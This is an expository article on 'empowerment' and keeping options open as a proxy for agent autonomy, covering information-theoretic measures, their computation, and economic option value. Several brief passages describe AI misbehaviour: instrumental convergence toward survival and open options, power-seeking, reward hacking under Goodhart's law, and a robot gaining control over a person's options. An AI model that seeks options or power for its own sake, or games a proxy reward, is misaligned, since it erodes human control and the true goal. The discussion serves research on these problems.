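# Keeping Options Open as a Proxy for Agent Autonomy

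## What does it mean for an agent to keep its options open?

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them: a person, an animal, a robot, a program that plays a game. Designers usually give an artificial agent a goal and judge it by how well it does. Since the mid-2000s, a smaller line of research has dealt with what an agent should do when nobody has given it a goal. The best-known answer is that it should keep its options open. An option here is a future state or course of action that the agent could still bring about, though in reinforcement learning the word also has a technical meaning, a reusable piece of behaviour. Option-preserving behaviour means acting to keep many different future states within reach, whether as a means to something else or for its own sake.

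Some researchers go further and use the number of options open to an agent as a proxy for its autonomy. This is appealing because they can count options, at least in simple worlds, but have no agreed unit for measuring autonomy.

### States, steps and bits

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step, and the agent's usual task is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time. Later rewards normally count for less, because a discount factor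 between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

A state is reachable if some sequence of the agent's actions can lead to it from the agent's current state within a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reachable set is the set of all reachable states. An absorbing state is one the agent can't leave, such as destruction or permanent shutdown.

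For example, an agent might stand in a hall with three one-way doors, which lead to a cell with 1 end-state, a study with 4 and a workshop with 16. The agent goes through one door, picks an end-state in that room and stays there for good, so the end-states are absorbing. An agent that enters the cell can no longer reach the other 20.

Researchers usually give such counts in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is how many times a single possibility must double to reach it. The cell, with one possibility, has 0 bits, the study has 2 (1 doubles to 2, then to 4), and the workshop, with 16 possibilities, has 4.

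| Where the agent is | End-states it can still reach | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 21 | about 4.4 |
| Workshop | 16 | 4 |
| Study | 4 | 2 |
| Cell | 1 | 0 |
| Any end-state | 1 (its own) | 0 |

The workshop has four times as many end-states as the study but only twice as many bits, because each doubling adds one bit, whether from 1 end-state to 2 or from 16 to 32. The number of end-states also depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent looks. An agent in the hall that looks one step ahead finds three rooms, each a single state, and has no reason to prefer any door. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds 21 end-states, 16 of them through the workshop door.

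Having options is also different from using them. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trained hiker, who can climb to a mountain peak and stay there ("being in control") or follow one of the many trails down ("actively exerting control"). In the workshop, the agent has four bits until it sits down, and then it has none.

### Where the proposal came from

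The proposal goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they were dissatisfied with the usual way of building adaptive systems, in which a designer writes and adjusts a new scoring function for every task. Animals manage without these hand-written functions. Evolution shapes what animals do, but in *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin and his co-authors doubted that a small population could learn enough from deaths alone. They wanted a single quantity that any creature could work out from local knowledge and use as a guide before it knew what it would need.

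The idea came from noticing that several things creatures already pursue give them more options. More sugar around a bacterium means a longer life and more places to move to. Higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that, other things being equal, a player should seek more mobility, which is the number of moves open to them.

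Counting moves is too crude, though, because, as Klyubin and colleagues pointed out, an agent might have a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result, and then it controls nothing. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. So they counted distinguishable results instead. Their measure, empowerment, is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions could carry into its later states. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." When there is no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which gives the 0, 2 and 4 bits of the three rooms.

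Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. It also includes only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon, who may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment. The definition needs no special rule for death. If a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero.

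*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) explains why the rule might work. One of its test cases is a pole that stands on a moving cart and falls over unless the cart keeps correcting for it. Empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. The paper concedes that it's easy to invent a task for which upright is wrong, such as letting the pole drop to the right. But an agent can easily drop an upright pole to the right, and raising one that is already lying on its right side is harder. The paper therefore claims only that a state with many options is a good first guess when a goal may suddenly emerge.

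Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle in sight and without comparing whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues interpret this as a preference for being prepared. They use options as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing. None of this work was about autonomy in the philosopher's sense, so using the number of options as a proxy for autonomy requires a further argument.

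AI safety researchers took up empowerment about a decade after its invention, at first as something to minimize. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considered ways to stop a robot from causing accidental damage without listing every object it might break. Empowerment seemed useful because it measures an agent's potential influence without specifying in advance what the influence is over. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment. If it has a key, it has more, because within a few steps it can get out and affect things elsewhere. A designer could subtract empowerment from the reward so that a cleaning robot would avoid carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there.

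Amodei and colleagues recognized that penalizing an agent's empowerment would not quite work as a way to limit its impact. A button that cuts power to a million houses gives the agent one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If someone nearby writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, even though its impact may be tiny. A robot penalized for having options might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

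Later safety work also sought to keep options open, but changed what was to be preserved. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) developed *relative reachability*, a penalty on an agent for making states harder to reach. It also considered maximising empowerment, and judged that this would discourage irreversible damage but reward the agent for interfering with its surroundings. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) aimed instead to protect the agent's ability to pursue the correct objective, whatever that turns out to be. It objected that empowerment can change abruptly with the choice of horizon, which is arbitrary.

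### Whose options, and what for?

As this history suggests, people who recommend keeping options open can have quite different things in mind.

People often mean that keeping options open is a means to other goals. Suppose a prize sits at one of the 21 end-states, all equally likely, and the agent will find out which only after it has gone through a door. The workshop gives it 16 chances in 21 of getting the prize, and the cell gives it 1. It should choose the workshop, even if it doesn't value options for their own sake. If it learns in the hall that the prize is in the cell, it should go into the cell. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and open options. Turner and colleagues have proved related theorems, which, as Ji and colleagues note, depend on assumptions about symmetry in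 the environment.

An agent can also keep options open as a final goal. Such an agent picks the workshop because it has 16 end-states, and still picks it after learning that the prize is in the cell. For example, *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) trains agents, without any external reward, to move to states from which they can carry out many different skills. In the survival game Crafter, the agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

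An agent's actions can also change the options of others. Suppose a person is in the hall and a robot has the keys to the three doors. If the robot locks the workshop, the person loses 16 of 21 end-states, while the robot's own options may not change at all. A designer can try to prevent this with a side-effect penalty, a term subtracted from the robot's reward when its actions close off states or goals that would otherwise have stayed attainable. The designer can also reward the robot directly for widening the person's options, and some recent work on AI assistance uses empowerment in this way. The robot's options can conflict with the person's, because a robot that holds all the keys has considerable control over where the person ends up and would lose some of it by handing them over.

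### Three meanings of autonomy

The word "autonomy" causes at least as much trouble. Three meanings matter here, and short names will keep them apart: independence, control and self-government.

Independence, or acting without outside instruction, is what autonomy usually means in robotics and artificial intelligence, according to Totschnig's *Fully autonomous AI* (2019). A self-driving car counts as autonomous because it chooses its own manoeuvres in traffic that nobody has prepared for it. Its designers set its purpose, to drive safely and efficiently from one place to another, and "autonomous" means only that it can carry out that purpose unaided. The European Union's AI Act, quoted in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, uses the term similarly when it covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

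Control is power over one's surroundings. Empowerment comes close to measuring this by definition, since Salge and colleagues define it as the control an agent has over its environment together with its ability to sense that control. It falls short in cases like the button and the million houses, where the agent has a great deal of power but very few bits of empowerment.

By self-government, philosophers usually mean directing oneself by values that are one's own. Totschnig traces the idea to Kant's phrase about giving oneself the law, and adds that an agent with a predetermined and unchangeable goal would not qualify, however capable it was. He thinks an artificial agent could qualify in principle, against the common view that no rational agent would change its own final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly separates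 autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act, and on some accounts the resources and power to get what one wants, while autonomy concerns whether those wants are authentically one's own. The encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) opens by warning that governing oneself does not guarantee more options later.

In the hall example, an agent can be autonomous in one of these senses but not in another. A robot that has a fixed instruction to enter the workshop and finds its own way there has independence and four bits of control, but by Totschnig's standard it has no self-government. A woman who thinks it over and walks into the cell because she wants the quiet has independence and self-government, but zero bits of control. The ambiguity also arises outside toy examples. A care robot and its patient can both be called "autonomous", but *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid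 carebots* points out that robot ethics and medical ethics construe the word differently.

### What would make the count a sound proxy?

A proxy is something one measures or maximises in place of the thing one cares about. A good proxy can stop being good once somebody relies on it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards the cars for high average speed. This is reasonable under ordinary driving, where higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when a learning algorithm maximises average speed, the correlation breaks down, and commutes end up longer than they were under ordinary driving. This pattern is called Goodhart's law. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the law in its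 familiar form, that a proxy stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine a very demanding standard for proxies. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true goal. Take a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its reward covers only the attic, it will prefer a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though the two rooms together matter more. A reward for the attic and the bedroom never produces such a reversal, but only because the robot chooses from a short list of fixed plans. Once every policy is allowed, including randomised ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy and a goal can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. It would be unfair to hold a count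 of options to that standard, but the worry behind it is practical. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to this kind of failure in five settings out of nine.

A fairer test follows Laidlaw and colleagues. Take a measure of open options, and take autonomy in one stated sense. The measure is a sound proxy if it meets two conditions:

1. Across the situations that agents ordinarily meet, the measure rises when autonomy rises and falls when autonomy falls, as a strong tendency if not in every single case.
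2. This remains true when an agent maximises the measure as hard as it can, and the agent's autonomy does not end up lower than it was under ordinary behaviour.

When the options belong to someone else, the autonomy in question is that person's, and the agent doing the maximising is the assistant.

The test is harder to apply to autonomy than to traffic, where anyone can add up the commuting times. Autonomy has no such total, so we have to find cases where people can agree, on other grounds, about who is more autonomous, and then check whether the count gives the same ranking. The count could easily pass this test as a measure of control but fail it as a measure of self-government. Its horizon also has to be fixed beforehand, because anyone who chose it afterwards could often get whichever answer they liked.

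## How can open options be measured?

The simplest way to measure open options is to choose a horizon of n steps, try every sequence of n actions from the agent's current state, and count the different states where those sequences end. In a maze where the agent can step in four directions or stand still, there are 5 sequences of one action, 25 of two and 5ⁿ of n. The number of different final squares is much smaller, because many sequences end on the same square and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

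This works as long as every action has one certain result. When results depend on chance, a state the agent would reach by luck one time in a million counts as much as a state it can enter whenever it likes. Empowerment deals with this using information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon devised for communication over noisy lines.

### From a count to bits

Write A for the agent's action and S′ for the state that follows. Entropy is the uncertainty about S′ beforehand, in bits:

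H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) log₂ p(s′)

The sum runs over all possible states, and p(s′) is the probability of each. If the states are all equally likely, entropy is simply the logarithm of their number. Conditional entropy, H(S′|A), is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for somebody who knows which action the agent took. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

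Mutual information is the amount an observer learns about the result from knowing the action. In the hall example, the workshop has 16 end-states. If the agent picks among them at random with equal probability, the mutual information is 4 bits. If it always picks the same one, the mutual information is 0, even though the other 15 were equally available.

So to measure what the agent could do, we need the largest mutual information that any way of choosing among the actions would give. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. For a telephone line, it is the most information that anyone can send reliably through the noise. For empowerment, the actions are what goes into the line and the later state is what comes out. Salge and colleagues define n-step empowerment in a state s accordingly:

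Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S′ | s)

Here S′ is the state after the nth action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions.

This reduces to a count when the outcomes of actions aren't random. Anyone who knows the actions then knows the resulting state, so H(S′|A) is 0 and only H(S′) is left. Entropy is highest when all the possible states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing among them with equal probability. With N reachable states, the empowerment is therefore log₂ N.

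### Reaching a state and controlling it

Now suppose an agent has two buttons, one for turning a lamp red and one for turning it green. Each button misses 10% of the time and produces the other colour. If the agent presses them equally often, both colours come up equally often, so H(S′) is 1 bit. Somebody who knows which button the agent pressed is still a little unsure of the colour:

H(S′|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

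That leaves about 0.53 bits, the most any mix of presses can give. A miss rate of one in ten reduces the agent's empowerment by nearly half.

If each button produces the wrong colour half the time, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment, because its choice of button makes no difference to the result. The plain count is still two, since both colours are still reachable. The main reason for preferring empowerment to a count is that a count includes outcomes the agent can reach but not control.

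At a miss rate of 90%, empowerment is back up to 0.53 bits, because an agent that knows its buttons are nearly always wrong can press the other one. Mutual information doesn't depend on labels. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out the awkward consequence that a relabelling can leave mutual information unchanged while reducing to zero the success rate of a decoder that has to guess the input from the output.

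The count and the bits can also rank two states differently when the agent has some control in both. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues compare two such states. From the first, the agent can reach either of two end-states with certainty. From the second, it can aim at any of three end-states, but it reaches the one it aims at 23 times in 30 and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The second state has the higher count, three against two, but only about 0.57 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first.

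### Finding the best mix of actions

The best mix of actions is usually less obvious than it was with the two lamp buttons, where pressing each equally often was best. Suppose the agent can leave a lamp off, which always works, or flick a faulty switch that lights it half the time. (The probabilities come from an example in the appendix of *The Geometry of Empowerment*.) Choosing each action half the time gives 0.311 bits. The agent gets the maximum, 0.322 bits, by using the faulty switch 40% of the time.

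The standard way to find this mix is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It goes like this:

1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting points work too, as long as no action starts at zero, because the algorithm can't bring it back.
2. Give each action a score for how much its results differ from those of the current mix: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)], where p(s′) is how often s′ comes up under the mix.
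3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Work out the scores again. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. Go back to step 3 until the estimate hardly changes.

In the lamp example, leaving the lamp off scores 0.415 in the first round and the faulty switch scores 0.208, so the probabilities move from 50/50 to about 54/46. They settle at 60/40, where both actions score 0.322, which is the empowerment.

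The algorithm requires a lot of computation. It needs the probability of every result for every action sequence, with a new set of probabilities for each state the agent might compare. Even without noise, finding the results means following the sequences to see where they end. In one block-building game, 12 possible actions and a horizon of 15 steps give about 15 quadrillion sequences.

Trying only a random sample of action sequences is a shortcut, but it can miss most of the states an agent could reach. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a narrow bridge to a large area full of new states. Only a very particular series of first steps leads over the bridge, so hardly any random sequence crosses it. The paper instead uses a tree search that spends more of its samples on first moves that have already led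 to new states. This method applies only to worlds with separate states and no randomness. Where positions and speeds vary continuously, the sum in step 2 becomes an integral, which takes a lot of computation even to approximate.

For large worlds, researchers now train neural networks to estimate empowerment. VIM, a method from 2015, trains a network to guess the agent's actions from their outcome. The better the network guesses, the more information the outcome must carry about the actions, so its performance gives a lower bound on the true value. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) builds a similar bound from a set of learned skills. However, a low estimate might mean either that a state offers few options or only that the agent hasn't yet learned to use the ones it has.

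### What the agent could do, does and believes it can do

The formula for n-step empowerment assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. This is called open-loop empowerment. In closed-loop empowerment, the agent can observe what has happened so far before it chooses its next action.

The difference can be large. Suppose a light comes on, red or green at random, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. When the light is red, the left button opens the left door and the right button opens the right door. When it is green, each button opens the other door. An agent that must choose a button before seeing the light opens each door half the time, whichever button it picks, so it has 0 bits. If it sees the light first, it can choose which door to open, so it has 1 bit.

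Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most situations, and nearly all the work they surveyed was open-loop. Recent work has mostly gone over to the closed-loop version, which fits how reinforcement learning agents actually behave. In place of a sequence of actions, the input is a skill Z, meaning a whole policy that reacts to events:

E(s) = max I(Z; S₊ | s)

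S₊ is the agent's state at a randomly drawn later moment, and the discount factor sets how late that moment tends to be. A factor of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps on average, and a factor of 0.5 to about 2. Ji and colleagues found that the factor changed where empowerment was high on a small grid divided in two by a wall with one doorway. With a factor of 0.5, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of each half, while with 0.95 it was highest around the doorway.

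*The Geometry of Empowerment* distinguishes between having options and using them. Potential empowerment is the maximum in both formulas, and effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make a similar distinction with an example from football. A player with the ball has high potential empowerment over where it goes next. But a player who wants to score and is in front of an open goal has only one thing to do, so the actual empowerment is small. By the same reasoning, an agent that always makes the same choice has zero actual empowerment, however many other choices it has.

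What an agent can do may also differ from what it believes it can do. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective if it is calculated from the true probabilities and subjective if it is calculated from the agent's own beliefs. They illustrate the role of knowledge with a T-shaped maze, where one arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The agent can go left, go right or look at a cue that shows which arm holds the cheese, but it can't leave an arm once it has entered.

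At the start, going left and going right look the same to the agent, since each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. It effectively has two actions, entering an arm or going to the cue, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In an arm, its empowerment is 0 bits because every action leads to the same observation. After the agent looks at the cue, it can tell the results of all three actions apart, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

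Only the agent's knowledge of the maze has changed. An onlooker who knew where the cheese was would have calculated 1.585 bits from the beginning. Salge and colleagues report the general result that, on average, empowerment is never lower when calculated with more knowledge of the current situation. Knowledge alone isn't enough, though. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) describes an agent that observes every hidden fact perfectly but has 0 bits of empowerment because its actions have no effect.

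### Measuring the variety of whole paths

Empowerment depends on where the agent could end up. Two other measures use the variety of the paths it could take on the way.

The first comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, considered a system that random disturbances keep pushing about, and took the entropy of all the paths it might follow from its present state X over the next stretch of time τ:

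S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X) d(path)

The constant k only sets the units. They then added a force that pushes the system in whatever direction makes this entropy grow fastest:

F(X, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

∇ stands for the direction and steepness of the increase, and T_c sets the strength of the force. In simulations, this force was enough to make a cart swing up a hanging pole and balance it.

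The formula for causal path entropy has no separate term for actions, so variety that comes from chance adds as much as variety that an agent could choose between. Empowerment subtracts H(S′|A), the part of the uncertainty that the agent's actions don't settle, but causal path entropy doesn't. Oddly, this means the force vanishes when the system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, which is the case where empowerment is easiest to calculate.

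Critics replied within the year. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, called it "only partially true" that the resulting behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, raised a more damaging objection. If time moves in steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step, and with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, each step's entropy depends only on the strength of the noise. In the same way, if somebody in an open field tosses a coin before each step to choose between left and right, ten steps contain 10 bits of path entropy wherever the walk begins. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, the path entropy is the same everywhere, so there is no direction in which to push.

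Kappen argued that this was true of the published examples. The walls in them reflect the moving objects without changing the entropy. If time is continuous, the path entropy is infinite unless it is measured relative to some reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer hadn't specified. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the more elaborate simulations, but not simple ones such as the balancing pole. If the objection holds, the stated formula doesn't explain why the pole swung up.

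The other measure does have a separate term for actions. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to fill as much of the space of possible paths as it can. A path through states sₜ by way of actions aₜ earns

R = −Σ γᵗ ln [π(aₜ|sₜ)^α · p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β]

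where π is the agent's policy, p is the probability of the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent earns more when it does something it rarely does and when something unlikely follows. On average this comes to

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)) ]

so α is the weight on variety in the agent's own actions, and β is the weight on variety in what happens next. Death earns nothing from then on, because a dead agent has only one thing left to do.

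Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that a measure must take this form if rarer paths count for more, the measure changes smoothly, and the value of a path is the sum of the values of its parts. Empowerment doesn't meet the last condition, because the mutual information of a long sequence isn't the sum of the mutual information of each step.

An occupancy-maximising agent has to use its options to be rewarded for them. If it found a state with 4 bits of empowerment and then repeated the same action there forever, it would get no reward for its own actions, while an empowerment-maximiser would still get credit for the 4 bits. The occupancy-maximising agent also gets credit for choices that make no difference. Choosing at random among a hundred actions with the same result gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of action entropy each time, even though those actions add nothing to empowerment.

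When β is positive, the measure also rewards noise, because it adds the term H(S′|A), which empowerment subtracts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that a negative β would approximate empowerment.

The two lamp buttons show how much the measures differ. Suppose the agent presses each button half the time and gives equal weight to both kinds of variety (α = β = 1). The entropy of the colour is used in place of causal path entropy over a single step.

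| Miss rate | Colours reachable | Empowerment (bits) | Entropy of the colour (bits) | Occupancy earned per press (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

As the buttons get worse, empowerment falls to nothing and occupancy doubles, while the other two columns don't move at all.

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats empowerment and occupancy as versions of one idea, in which an agent seeks variety within some limit. For empowerment, the variety must be controllable, and for occupancy, Kiefer argues, the agent must survive, because an agent that dies early can't visit many states. This comparison helps show what the two measures share, but their limits aren't interchangeable, because an agent can survive even if some of its actions have no effect.

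### Many bits that make little difference

Since empowerment subtracts noise, one might expect a high value to mean that the agent can do a lot. In some worlds there is a proof of this. *The Geometry of Empowerment* considers an agent that has learned a set of skills, then finds out what the rewards are, and picks the best skill for them. The rewards are random and favour no state over another. If the world has a finite list of states, Ji and colleagues prove that the average reward from the best skill is at least

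I(Z; S₊ | s) / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

which is about half the mutual information, if one measures it with natural logarithms. This partly confirms the old conjecture that empowerment is useful preparation for many goals.

But the bound is only a minimum, so a state with more bits isn't always the better place to start. The two sure targets described earlier have 1 bit and the three uncertain ones have 0.57, yet under the paper's assumptions the expected reward is about 0.80 for the two and 0.95 for the three. This ordering depends on the paper's choice to spread rewards more widely where there are more targets. With the same spread for every target, the two sure targets are narrowly ahead, at 0.56 to 0.55.

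The more serious problem arises when states vary continuously. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any of a million points, all within a millimetre of each other, and its sensors can tell them apart. That is about 20 bits, five times as many as in the workshop, even though the positions are interchangeable for nearly any purpose.

Ji and colleagues prove this. If K skills each lead to a different end-state, the mutual information is γ log K, but all K end-states can lie inside a ball of tiny radius ε. For any reward that changes no faster than distance does, the results of any two skills then differ by at most 2γε, however large K is. With a continuous range of end-states, empowerment is infinite, yet the choice between them still makes almost no difference to the reward.

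This can happen even in a world with finitely many states, if the rewards favour some differences over others. Ji and colleagues construct such a case, in which the agent has arbitrarily many bits of control but the rewards are the same for every outcome it controls, so it gains nothing from its choice of skill. *Prediction and Empowerment* has a similar example, in which an agent has m bits of control over a distractor but never learns anything about a hidden fact unrelated to the distractor.

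The practical remedy is to restrict what goes into the measure. For the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment only over the items the agent carries. Had they included its health, the agent would have gained empowerment by learning to lower its health on purpose. Wilson and colleagues had to simplify their maze for a related reason. The standard software version also reports the agent's position, so all three actions lead to different observations from the start, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent looks at the cue. They suggest calculating empowerment only over the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about.

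These restrictions are sensible, but choosing them requires knowing which differences matter. Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a measure that designers could use without having to make that kind of judgement.

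## Why would a rational agent keep its options open?

Economists were writing about the value of open options more than forty years before anyone defined empowerment. They found two good reasons for keeping options open. An agent may not know what it will want later, and it may learn something useful before it has to take a step it can't undo. Klyubin and colleagues added an argument from evolution. These arguments help explain why some options are worth having, but they don't show that an agent should have as many as possible.

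### Not knowing what one will want

Economic models usually give a person one fixed ranking of everything they might have now or in the future. *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962) was an early attempt to drop this assumption. In a later discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans described a ranking that allows for its own revision. Someone with such a ranking would give up some satisfaction today "in order to leave open more doors in the future". For example, a country might build factories that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised ones would be cheaper if it already knew what it would want to produce. Koopmans admitted that his speculations "did not carry very far", and thought the idea would be hard to formalise.

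David Kreps formalised the preference for keeping options open in 1979. In his model, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. Someone who is certain to want steak gains nothing from having salad on the menu too. More generally, anyone with a fixed ranking of dishes values a menu as much as their favourite dish on it. So if a person strictly prefers a menu with both dishes to either the steak-only menu or the salad-only menu, a fixed ranking cannot explain that preference.

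Kreps assumed that the person can rank all possible menus consistently, and added two axioms:

1. Adding items never makes a menu worse.
2. If adding some items to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either. For example, if fish adds nothing to a menu of steak, it adds nothing to a menu of steak and salad.

He proved that, with a finite number of items, a person's rankings satisfy these conditions exactly when there is a list of possible future tastes s, and a number U(z, s) for each item z under each taste, such that the person ranks menus by

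V(menu) = Σₛ max U(z, s)

where the maximum is over the items on the menu. In other words, the person chooses menus as if they expected to discover their taste before ordering, and then to order whatever suited it best.

Suppose there are two possible tastes. Under one, salad scores 5 and steak 0. Under the other, steak scores 8 and salad 0. Then the salad menu is worth 5, the steak menu 8, and the menu with both 13.

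These scores combine how likely a taste is with how much it matters. The 8 could stand for an 80% chance of a pleasure worth 10 or a 40% chance of one worth 20, and the person would choose the same menu either way. Ahn and Sarver separate the two by also looking at how often the person later orders each dish. These orders also show whether people predict their own tastes correctly, since someone may order a dish they had never expected to want. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) instead looks at how the demand for flexibility varies with outside circumstances.

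The first axiom of Kreps's theorem assumes that larger menus are never worse, so the theorem doesn't prove that a rational person must like them. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to people who sometimes prefer commitment. For example, someone trying to give up meat may sensibly choose a restaurant that doesn't serve steak.

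A person who knows exactly what they want can also have a reason to prefer a larger menu. *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice* (Barberà and Grodal, 2002) considers options that may disappear before the person can choose them. Suppose steak is worth 10 and salad 6, and the kitchen has a 20% chance of running out of each, independently. A menu with only steak is worth 8 on average. Adding salad raises this to 8.96, because salad is sometimes there when steak isn't.

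### Learning before an irreversible step

The other economic argument applies even to people whose tastes never change. Suppose somebody owns a forest and would be paid 16 to clear it now. Clearing is permanent. If the owner keeps the forest, it will turn out to be worth either 30 or 0, with equal probability, and the owner can still be paid 8 to clear it later.

An owner who learns the forest's value before deciding again will keep it if it is worth 30 and clear it for 8 if it is worth nothing. Keeping it for now is therefore worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 8 = 19, which is more than 16.

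An owner who won't learn anything has to choose one plan for both cases. Keeping the forest for good is worth 15 on average, and clearing it later is worth 8. Clearing it now is worth 16, so this owner should do that. The best decision therefore depends on whether the owner will learn.

The difference between 19 and 15 is the quasi-option value of the forest, which is 4. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is what the forest turns out to be worth and C is what clearing it later pays, then

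quasi-option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C])

where E stands for the average over what might happen. The result can't be negative, because someone who knows which case has come about can always do at least as well as someone who must choose one plan for every case. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value in economics, which does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative.

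The gain of 4 comes entirely from the half of cases in which the forest is worthless and the owner can still clear it for 8. To get it, the owner needs both the information and the ability to act on it:

| Value of keeping the forest for now | Owner can clear it later | Owner can't clear it later |
|---|---|---|
| Owner learns its worth | 19 | 15 |
| Owner doesn't learn its worth | 15 | 15 |

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, used this kind of reasoning to argue that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs generally justifies some restriction on it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and then treat it as certain. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible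 decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) applies the same logic to companies, which usually can't get their money back after building a factory but can often wait before they build. Dixit and Pindyck, who developed this approach, measured how much the freedom to wait is worth to a decision-maker. An owner who had to decide about the forest today would clear it and get 16. An owner who can wait and learn has 19, so the freedom to wait is worth 3.

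Fisher argued that this measure and the quasi-option value are equivalent, while *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) treats them as separate concepts. The forest example supports Traeger. The measures agree only when keeping the forest would be the best choice even without learning, and here it wouldn't be. Learning adds 4 to the value of keeping the forest, but the owner should pay at most 3 for the chance to wait. If waiting cost more than 3, the owner should clear the forest now, even though the quasi-option value is still 4.

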